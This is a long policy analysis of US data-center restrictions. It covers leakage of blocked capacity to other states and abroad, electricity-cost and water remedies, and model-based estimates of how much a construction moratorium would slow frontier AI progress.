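An American company doesn't need permission to move its chips to another state, but it may need a license to move them abroad. A US rule of October 2023 required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, one in each country. By Epoch AI's formula, each company's chips would be enough for a site of less than 100 MW. Licensing can therefore keep projects that move abroad far smaller than the sites frontier developers now use. But an administration that wants American AI to spread can issue more licenses, unless Congress passes something like the export clause in the Sanders bill.

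Security may matter more to the companies themselves. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training. A developer has to put the weights in any data center that trains or runs the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the Gulf states' close ties to the Chinese government. A company might keep its newest model in the United States and run older ones abroad.

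A company that serves its foreign customers from data centers in Johor or London has more American capacity left for research. AI-risk advocates therefore can't ignore data centers moving abroad just because frontier training stays in the United States.

Financing also limits construction abroad. S&P found a $20 billion funding gap in Malaysia's planned data centers. War has raised insurance costs in the Gulf, where Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long conflict would drop the Emirates to sixth place in their ranking, about 8% behind the United States. Governments elsewhere offer financial incentives to builders. India's twenty-year tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100 MW site, about as much as opening a year sooner.

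### How much room there is abroad

The Asia-Pacific region opened about 1.4 GW of data centers in the first half of 2026, and had 4.8 GW under construction and another 21.7 GW planned, according to Cushman & Wakefield (2026). Knight Frank expects the combined capacity of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to grow from about 0.5 GW in 2025 to 1.7 GW in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana site.

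Foreign markets could absorb the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expected American restrictions to delay. They would need much longer than a year to replace a full year of American construction, because the Asia-Pacific region is building only about an eighth of the 38 GW due to open in the United States in 2027. The share of blocked capacity built abroad should therefore fall as restrictions spread. A national moratorium would lead to a much smaller share being built elsewhere than a county one would, at least for the first few years.

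Plans for data centers abroad are no more reliable than plans in the United States. DC Byte counted 5,775 MW of data centers in Johor in 2025, but 8% of that capacity was operating and 60% was at an early stage. Malaysian data centers drew 850 MW in 2025, 55% of the power approved for them. Malaysia now fines operators that use less than 85% of the power they reserve.

### Opposition abroad

Residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first public protest against a data center in February 2026, complaining about dust and fearing for their water supply. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, quotes a resident who had bought a house for its view of green hills that builders have since leveled. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that a project in Kota Damansara,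 near Kuala Lumpur, went on hold after a July dispute with neighbors.

Malaysian officials have put conditions on new data centers. Johor rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, partly because developers' plans didn't match the utilities' schedules, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. The state has also banned the types of data center that use the most water. But the federal government says it has been turning away data centers unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. That should discourage anyone hoping that foreign resistance will slow AI, since the restriction leaves more power for AI.

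A property analyst told Reuters that tighter rules in Malaysia may push investment to Thailand, where developers are already planning larger campuses. Development that already shifted from Singapore to Johor could then shift again, with some delay each time. JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, for reasons that included residents' objections.

### American companies abroad and Chinese developers

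If Microsoft builds in Johor because it couldn't build in Virginia, the same American company still gets the computing power, a little later. A Chinese developer gaining ground because American companies have less computing power would be a different kind of loss, which could happen without any data center moving.

Blocking data centers in the United States does not directly give Chinese companies more chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the AI chips China made in 2025 had 1% to 4% of the total computing power of those the United States made, and they expect 1% to 2% in 2026. China has enough electricity and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, so it is short of chips rather than sites. In 2025 it had about 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, compared with about three-quarters for the United States.

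Chinese companies could still gain indirectly. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, already has a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and Tencent and Alibaba have invested there. If American buyers had fewer data centers ready, chipmakers would have more chips to sell to everyone else, including foreign data centers that rent to Chinese developers. How much Chinese companies gained would depend on export licenses, which the US government can tighten without stopping construction at home.

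The American lead could also shrink without any of this, if American companies slowed down while Chinese companies kept their pace. Whether a smaller lead would make AI more dangerous is a separate question.

### An illustration with low and high leakage

Suppose that restrictions block 10 GW of American capacity due to open in 2028. The figures below are invented to show how the rate changes the result:

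| | Low leakage | High leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Rebuilt elsewhere in the US | 2 GW | 7 GW |
| Rebuilt abroad | 1 GW | 2 GW |
| Leakage rate | 30% | 90% |
| Removed | 7 GW | 1 GW |

Blocking data centers would cut the 62.2 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028 by about 11% if little of the blocked capacity is built elsewhere, and by less than 2% if most of it is.

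The table assumes that replacement data centers open on time. If each one instead opens a year late, all 10 GW are missing in the first year in both cases. Over three years, the low-leakage case loses 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 gigawatt-years of computing, and the high-leakage case loses 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The low-leakage loss is then twice the high-leakage loss, rather than seven times. A restriction can therefore still delay AI companies by a year when almost all the blocked data centers are built elsewhere, if the replacements open a year late.

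The high-leakage column is probably more accurate for the local moratoria of 2026, because most places in the country have no restrictions. A long freeze in Texas would be harder for developers to avoid by moving, because other states would have to find the power for so many projects.

### Evidence that would settle the rate

Researchers can't measure leakage by tracking buildings alone, because a company rarely announces that a campus in one state replaces one refused in another. A better method is to record how much capacity each large AI company planned to open by a given date, then check after a refusal whether its total fell, stayed the same or arrived late.

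The count also has to allow for relocated projects crowding out others. If a project that left Michigan takes the last spare power in an Ohio county, it may push out another project that would have gone there. The first developer would then have replaced its site, but the country would have one fewer data center than if the project had stayed in Michigan.

Texas could provide the best test. If Hinojosa imposes her promised freeze, researchers can compare later construction in other states with forecasts from before the freeze. If those states gain about as much as Texas loses, leakage is close to 100%. If they gain little, developers are either waiting for Texas to reopen or giving up, and researchers could tell which only from the following two years. For tracking moves abroad, the most useful records would be American companies' foreign leases and their applications for chip-export licenses,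 though the government does not routinely publish the applications.

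## Whether cost and climate objections can be met while AI keeps growing

A developer can also stay at its site and address the complaint. Greenidge kept its computers by accepting a lower emissions limit, and the developer of Project Jupiter in New Mexico responded to objections about its turbines by switching to fuel cells. If companies can also resolve objections about electricity bills, the grid, the climate and water, opponents with those concerns could get what they want while AI companies build as much as before. AI-risk advocates would then lose allies without having slowed AI development.

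### How data centers raise other people's bills

The average US electricity price rose more than 6% in the year to November 2026 and 39% over five years, faster than inflation, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centers caused only part of the increase, and their share varies by region. They affect other customers' bills mainly through the cost of wires and the price of generating capacity.

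Utilities can charge all their customers for a data center's power lines. Maryland's ratepayer advocate has complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, charges customers for lines that data centers need and that benefit no one else (Howland 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

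PJM also pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It sets the price by auction, and customers pay that price through their electricity suppliers for all the capacity they need. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) gives the price as $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 and $269.92 for 2025/26. The price has been above $300 in every auction since, and the yearly total has risen from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion.

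A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand pays about $2.60 a month for capacity at the first price and about $24.60 at the second. The $22 difference is close to the increase in New Jersey, where the state utility board reported that bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02 a month in June 2025 and named capacity prices as the main cause. The household may pay more without using any more electricity. The price rose partly because PJM forecast more demand from data centers, and that forecast can raise the price even if some of them never open. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

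A new data center can lower other customers' electricity bills as well as raise them. In Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, describe modeling dozens of scenarios in which one very large customer joins the grid. The modeled customer cut everyone else's rates by about 6% or raised them by about 9%, depending mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used as much power as promised, and how much the rules required it to pay.

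Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 1 million megawatt-hours at the same price as everyone else.

| | Added yearly cost | Sales (million MWh) | Price per MWh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grid has spare capacity | $30 million | 11 | $94 | −6% |
| The utility must build plants and lines | $200 million | 11 | $109 | +9% |
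| The utility builds, but the data center never opens | $200 million | 10 | $120 | +20% |

### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is meant to prevent the second and third cases. The utility puts very large customers in a separate class and sets their rate to cover the cost of serving them. These customers sign long contracts with a minimum payment owed even if they use little power, post collateral, and pay a fee if they leave early. In the table's last row, a minimum payment of 85% of the added cost would bring in $170 million, leaving other customers to cover $30 million. Their price would rise 3% instead of 20%.

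Ohio's utility commission approved one of the first of these tariffs in July 2025, for AEP Ohio, which had stopped connecting data centers while it waited. For up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up, new data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio's queue then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Much of the 17 GW drop probably came from requests that developers had also made elsewhere or had no customer for, so the queue shrank much more than construction did.

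One Oregon power company raised data centers' bills by 30% and cut residential costs by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. Households may barely notice a cut that small.

State tariffs also have limits. FERC's rules determine which transmission costs reach a state, and state regulators may be unable to trace those costs to a particular data center (Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, 2026). Tariffs don't lower the capacity price either, so even when a data center pays in full for its own capacity, nearby households can still pay about 11 times the 2024/25 price for the capacity they already used.

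PJM's plan to fix its shortage raises the same problem. The latest auction came up 6.8 GW short, and PJM proposed to buy that much new supply on contracts of up to 15 years. The Energy News Beat calculates that this could cost up to $1.38 billion a year before the new plants earn anything. Under the original plan, all customers in each zone would have shared the bill. On September 29 FERC suspended the plan over who should pay. The Department of Energy then urged PJM to charge the data centers, and PJM promised a revised plan by October 29 (Howland (2026), in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

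### From a pledge to a federal law

On March 4, 2026, major cloud companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to accept separate rates and pay for power capacity whether or not they use it, according to Congress.wiki (2026). Latitude Media describes the new state tariffs as binding versions of the pledge.

The Ratepayer Protection Act would have turned the pledge into a weak federal standard. State commissions would have had to consider charging customers above 100 MW for the upgrades they need, but could have decided against it. The House passed the bill by 417 to 3. It failed in the Senate on September 30 with 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it a fraud because it was optional. Democrats also did not want to give a victory to its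 Republican sponsor, Jon Husted, who was five weeks from an election that he went on to lose.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much tougher bill in February. The US Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would require any data center of 20 MW or more that was not yet operating to get all its power, including backup, from sources separate from the grid. This would take effect 180 days after the bill became law. Existing sites could stay connected for ten years if the Secretary of Energy certified each year that they did not raise anyone's rates, and they could pay credits to offset any increase. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

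The GRID Act could slow AI more than its sponsors intend. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-center operators, expects that nearly every project opening after the 180 days would need its own generation. Turbines are sold out, yet a half-built project expecting a grid connection would have six months to find generators. But the minimum penalty, $365 million a year, is more than a 20 MW site would earn by renting out its computers but only about 3% of what a 1 GW site would earn. Unless the government set a higher fine, the biggest AI companies could afford to ignore the law. The bill would also do little for the climate, since most of the generators would burn gas.

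Congress passed neither bill, but it did put a binding rule on costs into BAAJA, the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) lists the main terms:

- Data centers must bear all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them.
- A utility must get financial guarantees from the operator before it builds anything for a data center.
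- An operator that ends its contract may still owe its share.
- Utilities can't pass extra retail costs tied to data centers on to other customers.

FERC has 90 days to propose detailed rules, so the terms are still open. The last one will be hard to apply to capacity prices, because nobody can say exactly how much of an auction price comes from data centers.

The companies can easily afford higher transmission costs. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman et al., 2026) estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the law, $35 billion more than under current policy. The extra $35 billion is less than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building one gigawatt of AI capacity.

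### Grid strain and the Duke study

Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, examines how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new customers cut back during those hours.

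The study used hourly demand in 22 regions, which together cover 95% of the country's peak, and treated the past seasonal peak as the most that planners were prepared to serve. It then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much energy the new customers would have to give up to keep total demand below that peak. It raised the load until that energy reached a set share of the new customers' yearly use.

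Suppose a region's electricity demand peaks at 100 GW and it gains data centers that draw a steady 10 GW. To keep the peak at 100 GW, the data centers have to cut back whenever other demand goes above 90 GW. If that happens in 73 hours of the year and the average cut is 3 GW, they lose 219 of a possible 87,600 gigawatt-hours, or 0.25%.

At that rate, the country could add 76 GW, about 10% of its peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. At 0.5%, it could add nearly 100 GW. S&P Global reports that 18 GW of that would be in PJM and 10 GW in the main Texas grid. Cutbacks would average under three hours, according to Mother Jones (2025).

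This is compatible with Ontiveros and colleagues' forecast that the grid will have no spare generating capacity by 2027, because they were counting capacity at the peak. But the Duke figure is an upper estimate of what the grid could take in practice:

- The method treats each region as a single pool. A region can have plenty of idle power plants while the line into a particular county is full.
- Utilities repair plants in spring and autumn, so some of the equipment that looks idle is unavailable.
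- Electric cars and new factories will use some of the same room.
- The operator has to trust that the data centers really will cut back when asked. If they fail to do so on the hottest afternoon of the year, the result could be a blackout.

How data centers cut their use of grid power also matters. The American Public Power Association lists using on-site generators, moving work to other facilities and reducing operations. Neighbors who already object to diesel exhaust won't welcome the generators. AI data centers should be better able than most to reduce operations, because an AI developer can pause a training run more easily than a bank can stop processing payments.

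Agreeing to cut power use at times costs a data-center company little compared with the income from opening sooner. Cutting 0.25% of a year's energy equals a complete shutdown of about 22 hours. At $10 million to $12 million of yearly rental income per megawatt, that costs $25,000 to $30,000 per megawatt, while opening a year earlier brings in $10 million or more. Six regional grid operators have proposed rules for large customers that include flexible service, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

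Flexible connections should alarm an AI-risk advocate. Connecting 76 GW of new load to the grid would accommodate roughly a year of data-center construction at the pace SemiAnalysis expects for 2028. A ratepayer group that won flexible connections would resolve its own complaint but also remove one of the main delays in building AI data centers.

### Emissions, and how fast clean power arrives

US data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024. At the grid's average of roughly 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that would have caused about 70 million tons of emissions, around 1% of the country's greenhouse gas total. The concern is mostly about growth. A 1 GW site running all year on its own gas turbines, at the 36% efficiency typical of such equipment, would emit about 4.4 million tons, four times what Earthjustice expected Greenidge to emit near full capacity.

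A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its data center uses and still run the data center on gas at night. Supplying a steady gigawatt from solar alone would take about 4 GW of panels, plus enough batteries for nights and cloudy weeks, because panels average about a quarter of their maximum output. Developers can put up panels in a year or two, but the best sites are often far from the data center and need new transmission lines. Nuclear plants run day and night but take much longer to build. Even restarting a closed reactor can take years. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of one at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart in 2028.

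Gas is quicker mainly when developers install rented turbines or small engines on their own sites, because utilities also wait years for a new gas plant.

BAAJA may help with both cost and climate. The case for the law is that wind and solar farms depend most on new power lines, which are hard to get approved (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). The American Clean Power Association, a renewables industry group, welcomed the law. WXXI News reports that Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon thinks it will bring a flood of gas for data centers while Trump obstructs transmission for renewables. His fear seems reasonable for the next two years, because federal agencies answer to a president who has tried to block wind farms.

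Companies can therefore meet the climate objection eventually, but probably not while building as fast as they want. Of the remedies here, a strict rule that new data centers run only on new clean power would slow AI the most, because developers would have to wait for the power. Neither the pledge nor BAAJA contains such a rule.

### Water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters (17 billion gallons) of water in 2023. About 580,000 Americans use that much at home in a year. That is little nationally, but each data center takes its water from one place, usually a town's supply. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop in Georgia, cites an estimate that data centers there could need as much as 25% of a community's supply. It adds that developers often choose sites south of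 Atlanta, where water is scarcer.

How much water a site uses depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100 MW data center that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 3.5 million liters a day, roughly what 11,000 people use at home. Dry cooling works like a car radiator and evaporates almost no water. A closed loop recirculates the same water past the chips, but it saves water overall only if the heat then goes into the air without evaporation. Adiabatic systems fall in between because they spray water only in hot weather.

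Google publishes water use for individual sites, and it varies widely. Its data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 1 billion gallons in 2024. Its air-cooled site in Pflugerville, Texas, consumed about 10,000 gallons, although that site is much smaller.

Dry cooling uses more electricity because fans and chillers replace evaporation. Assuming it raised total power from 1.2 to 1.3 times IT capacity, a site with 1 GW of IT capacity would draw another 100 MW, enough for about 84,000 homes. Power plants also use water, so generating the extra electricity would offset some of the water saved. Even so, a company can pay to resolve a local water complaint at a price that is low compared with the cost of its chips. Rogers and colleagues also suggest limits during droughts, higher prices for heavy users and public reporting of water use, none of which would stop a company that was willing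 to pay.

### Whether opponents would leave

Some opponents have asked only for protection from higher bills, and they may soon have it, at least nominally. Hawley, for example, wants a national pause only until Congress guarantees that rates won't rise. The White House presents BAAJA as that guarantee, but Hawley voted against it and could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover capacity prices. Whether he still asks for a moratorium in 2027 will show how well a cost rule can win over an opponent who gives costs as his reason.

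Other opponents have already turned down this kind of offer. In June, Representative Frank Pallone called the cost bills before his committee "not nearly enough" and asked for a national moratorium at the same meeting, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Food & Water Watch also rejected the Ratepayer Protection Act (Portuondo (2026), *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). On November 30, dozens of climate activists protested against BAAJA outside Hakeem Jeffries's office in Brooklyn, although the bill would make data centers pay more (Down To Earth (2026), *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny*). These opponents might still accept a stronger bill, or one that doesn't also help pipelines, but their opposition suggests that the organized campaign won't dissolve when electricity bills stop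 rising.

Many complaints have nothing to do with bills, water or the climate. Brookings mentions noise, light, fear for jobs and the power of big technology companies, and argues that people see data centers as the physical form of companies they distrust. More than half of the opponents' arguments in Koyama and colleagues' Reddit study would remain even if companies fixed every problem with water, power and other resources. In an ABC News poll cited by American Journal News, 72% opposed data centers in their own community and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the country. The second number should be much lower if people minded only the noise and the view.

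In Tucson, Arizona, a developer's concession on water use helped a large data center called Project Blue go ahead, but it didn't win over opponents. In August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site, although the developer had offered to pay for a pipeline carrying recycled wastewater and to put back as much water as it used. The developer then switched to a closed cooling system, which needs almost no water but more electricity, and went ahead on county land outside the city. State regulators approved a power contract that December, and local opponents kept fighting the project over its energy use.

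The remedies may matter most by winning over officials. A developer needs only a majority on a county board or utility commission, and members who were worried about rates or wells can vote yes once the developer has addressed those concerns. Residents who object to the building itself would still turn up at hearings, but fewer officials would side with them.

For now, though, the largest complaint, high electricity bills, is likely to last. PJM's auctions have already set prices above $300 through May 2029, so households from New Jersey to Illinois will keep paying them whatever FERC decides about transmission. People there will probably still be angry about their bills during the 2028 elections, even if every new data center covers its own costs.

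## How far fewer data centers would slow frontier AI

If restrictions stop some data centers and developers don't replace them, AI companies end up with less compute than they planned. That delays their next models only if compute is their main constraint and they can't make up for the loss another way.

### Power, chips and money

To add compute, a company needs chips, a building with power to run them, and money to pay for both. The scarcest of the three limits how much it can add, and restricting another has no effect until that one becomes the scarcest. In an invented example, AI companies can get enough chips next year to fill 20 GW of new data centers, and developers will have 24 GW of powered buildings ready. Blocking 3 GW of buildings would still leave room for all the chips, but blocking 8 GW would leave room for only 16 GW of them, and the other 4 GW would sit in storage.

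Many news reports treat power as the constraint. Los Angeles Times' *Data centers in Silicon Valley stand empty, awaiting power* (2025) describes a data center in Santa Clara, California, that was still an empty shell six years after Digital Realty applied to build it in 2019. The city's utility doesn't expect to finish the necessary upgrades until 2028. But that site and an empty one nearby are weak evidence about frontier AI, because they are small and meant for cloud customers who need to be close. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus for OpenAI, is a better example. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle gave notice of force majeure, which protects a company when outside events stop it from meeting a contract, after regulators blocked a gas pipeline to the site. The article also cites Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, who warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips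 and too few working data centers.

Chips are scarce too, especially memory. Ben Yeh of the research firm Omdia estimates in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* that memory costs have risen about fivefold since early 2025 because AI data centers are taking supply from consumer products.

In 2027, chip supply could become a tighter limit than data-center capacity. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of IT capacity to open in the United States that year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling. Filling two-thirds of the new US capacity with AI chips would therefore take at least as many chips, measured by power use, as the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. If chipmakers can't supply that many, some new data centers will lack chips, and delaying 2.3 GW of construction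 will slow AI companies little or not at all.

Money is more likely to limit how fast frontier AI advances later in the decade. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but it may wait one to two years for a data center and four to five for a new chip factory. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next step therefore have to wait longer each time. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay it until around 2035.

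*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion from funding alone, arguing that companies can't keep raising their spending at the current rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Compute for the largest training runs would then grow about 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better hardware provides without extra spending, instead of 3.55-fold. A restriction that took effect in 2030 might therefore block data centers that companies could no longer afford anyway.

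In late 2026, powered sites and chips are both scarce, and neither is clearly the main limit on the industry as a whole. A company waiting for a particular campus is short of power. Nationally, though, a delay of 2.3 GW is small enough that a chip shortage could hide its effect, while a freeze on a large part of new construction would almost certainly make powered buildings the constraint. The estimates below assume that power is already the constraint, so they are on the high side for small restrictions.

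### The stock and the additions

A moratorium on construction would leave existing data centers running. Goldman Sachs expected the United States to have about 64 GW installed at the end of 2026. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a March 2026 post that favors a treaty against superintelligence, argues that a construction freeze would probably do little, partly because AI companies could move their existing compute to the work they value most.

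Frontier AI has depended on growth in compute, however, with training compute rising about fivefold a year. A company whose total compute stopped growing could still train another model as large as its last one, but it couldn't train a much larger one without taking compute from other uses. A moratorium cuts each year's additions, so its effect depends on how closely AI progress follows the growth of compute.

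### Research compute and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, while the compute that AI companies used for research grew exponentially at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the growth of time horizons.

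Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. An algorithm that is twice as efficient therefore counts the same as twice the compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

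When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Research compute is the compute used for training and experiments, which the model assumes grow at the same rate. γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

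To check that γ is constant, they compared models that differed in compute but shared the same algorithms, using two families released in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated Qwen's from scores on other tests. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. That rose to 95% after they corrected for Meta having trained its larger models on no more data than its smaller ones.

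The line flattened a little at the top, and two families is a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The test also covers only the first equation. A moratorium would reduce experiments as well as training runs, and the effect of fewer experiments depends on the second equation, for which the paper has no comparable test.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. If compute instead kept growing at its 2018–2025 rate, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slower growth, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

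These delays come from one company's budget and don't require a moratorium, but they give an idea of how much a lasting cut in growth could slow AI. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and AI would reach week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The model assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by compute, not by the number or skill of researchers. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over the research and improve their own software ever faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before anything like that begins. In an alternative version they tested, where human researchers also matter, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

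### What the faster trend of 2026 changes

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later corrected recent results downward by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. Even a four-month doubling time is 1.75 times the growth rate in the data behind the model.

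If the time horizon grows in proportion to research compute, its recent faster growth means that compute must be growing faster too. In OpenAI's data, the two had been growing at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year for a seven-month doubling time. To match the time horizon's current growth, compute would have to grow about eightfold a year. Epoch AI's figures show no such jump, and the record for computing capacity at a single site is still growing about 3.3-fold a year.

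Something besides compute growth therefore seems to have made time horizons grow faster. Developers may have found better training methods that gave a one-time increase in the gain from each unit of compute. In that case, proportionality could still hold from the new starting point, and a moratorium would slow progress by the same percentage as before. Or AI tools may already be speeding up research on their own, a possibility the model excludes. A moratorium would then slow progress by less. The trend alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

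The faster trend, in which time horizons double every four months, shortens the delays for the nearer milestones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, time horizons would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, about 14 months later. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by the summer of 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so the four-year delay for that milestone would disappear. This projection is shaky, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

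### Stopping compute growth in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the AI Futures Model, in which AI speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares it with earlier models that also multiply software efficiency by training compute and let AI take over a growing share of research tasks. The AI Futures Model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which the group defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

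In an online discussion of Sanders's planned bill in March 2026, one of the model's developers ran two versions of a freeze:

| | Automated coder | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

The 2027 freeze makes progress about four times slower. The developer estimates, partly from surveys and interviews, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and the number of researchers about twofold, so compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. If experiment compute stops growing, software progress gradually falls toward 30% of its normal speed, averaging about half over the first 12 years. Software improvements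 supply around half of AI progress, and the freeze rules out the larger training runs that supply the rest, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its normal speed over that period.

The share of AI progress that comes from software is uncertain. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates ranging from Epoch AI's 35% to his own 55%. In the same calculation, these estimates imply that progress would continue at 18% to 28% of its normal speed.

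A freeze that starts in 2029 delays the automated coder by only one year, compared with nine in the first case, because companies would already have built most of the compute they needed for it and research slows only gradually after compute stops growing. Builders have already started on roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027, so a moratorium passed early that year would take effect mostly in 2028 or later, which is closer to the 2029 freeze than to the first case. Compute would also keep growing during a moratorium wherever companies could still install better chips.

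In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose settings the developer had used, had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that forecast, a freeze in 2029 would come after the automated coder had arrived and could slow only later progress. The project's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, which a company under political pressure might not do.

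The two models' predictions differ most if compute stops growing altogether. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, the time horizon eventually stops growing too. In their version with human researchers, about 10% of the earlier growth remains, compared with about 25% in the AI Futures Model. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about how much researchers, whether people or AI systems, can achieve without running more experiments. Even in the AI Futures Model, more coding labor alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

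### A worked example

Goldman Sachs expects US data-center capacity to grow from 64 GW to 90 GW in 2027. Whitfill and colleagues' model measures growth logarithmically, so every doubling counts equally whatever the starting size. Growth in 2027 would be ln(90 ÷ 64) = 0.341.

Removing the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expected restrictions to delay leaves 87.7 GW and lowers growth by about 8%, to 0.315. Goldman estimates that 45% of planned capacity is in states likely to tighten their rules. Suppose all those states blocked everything for a year, which goes far beyond any forecast, and this removed 45% of the additions, or 11.7 GW. Growth would then be about 41% lower, at 0.202.

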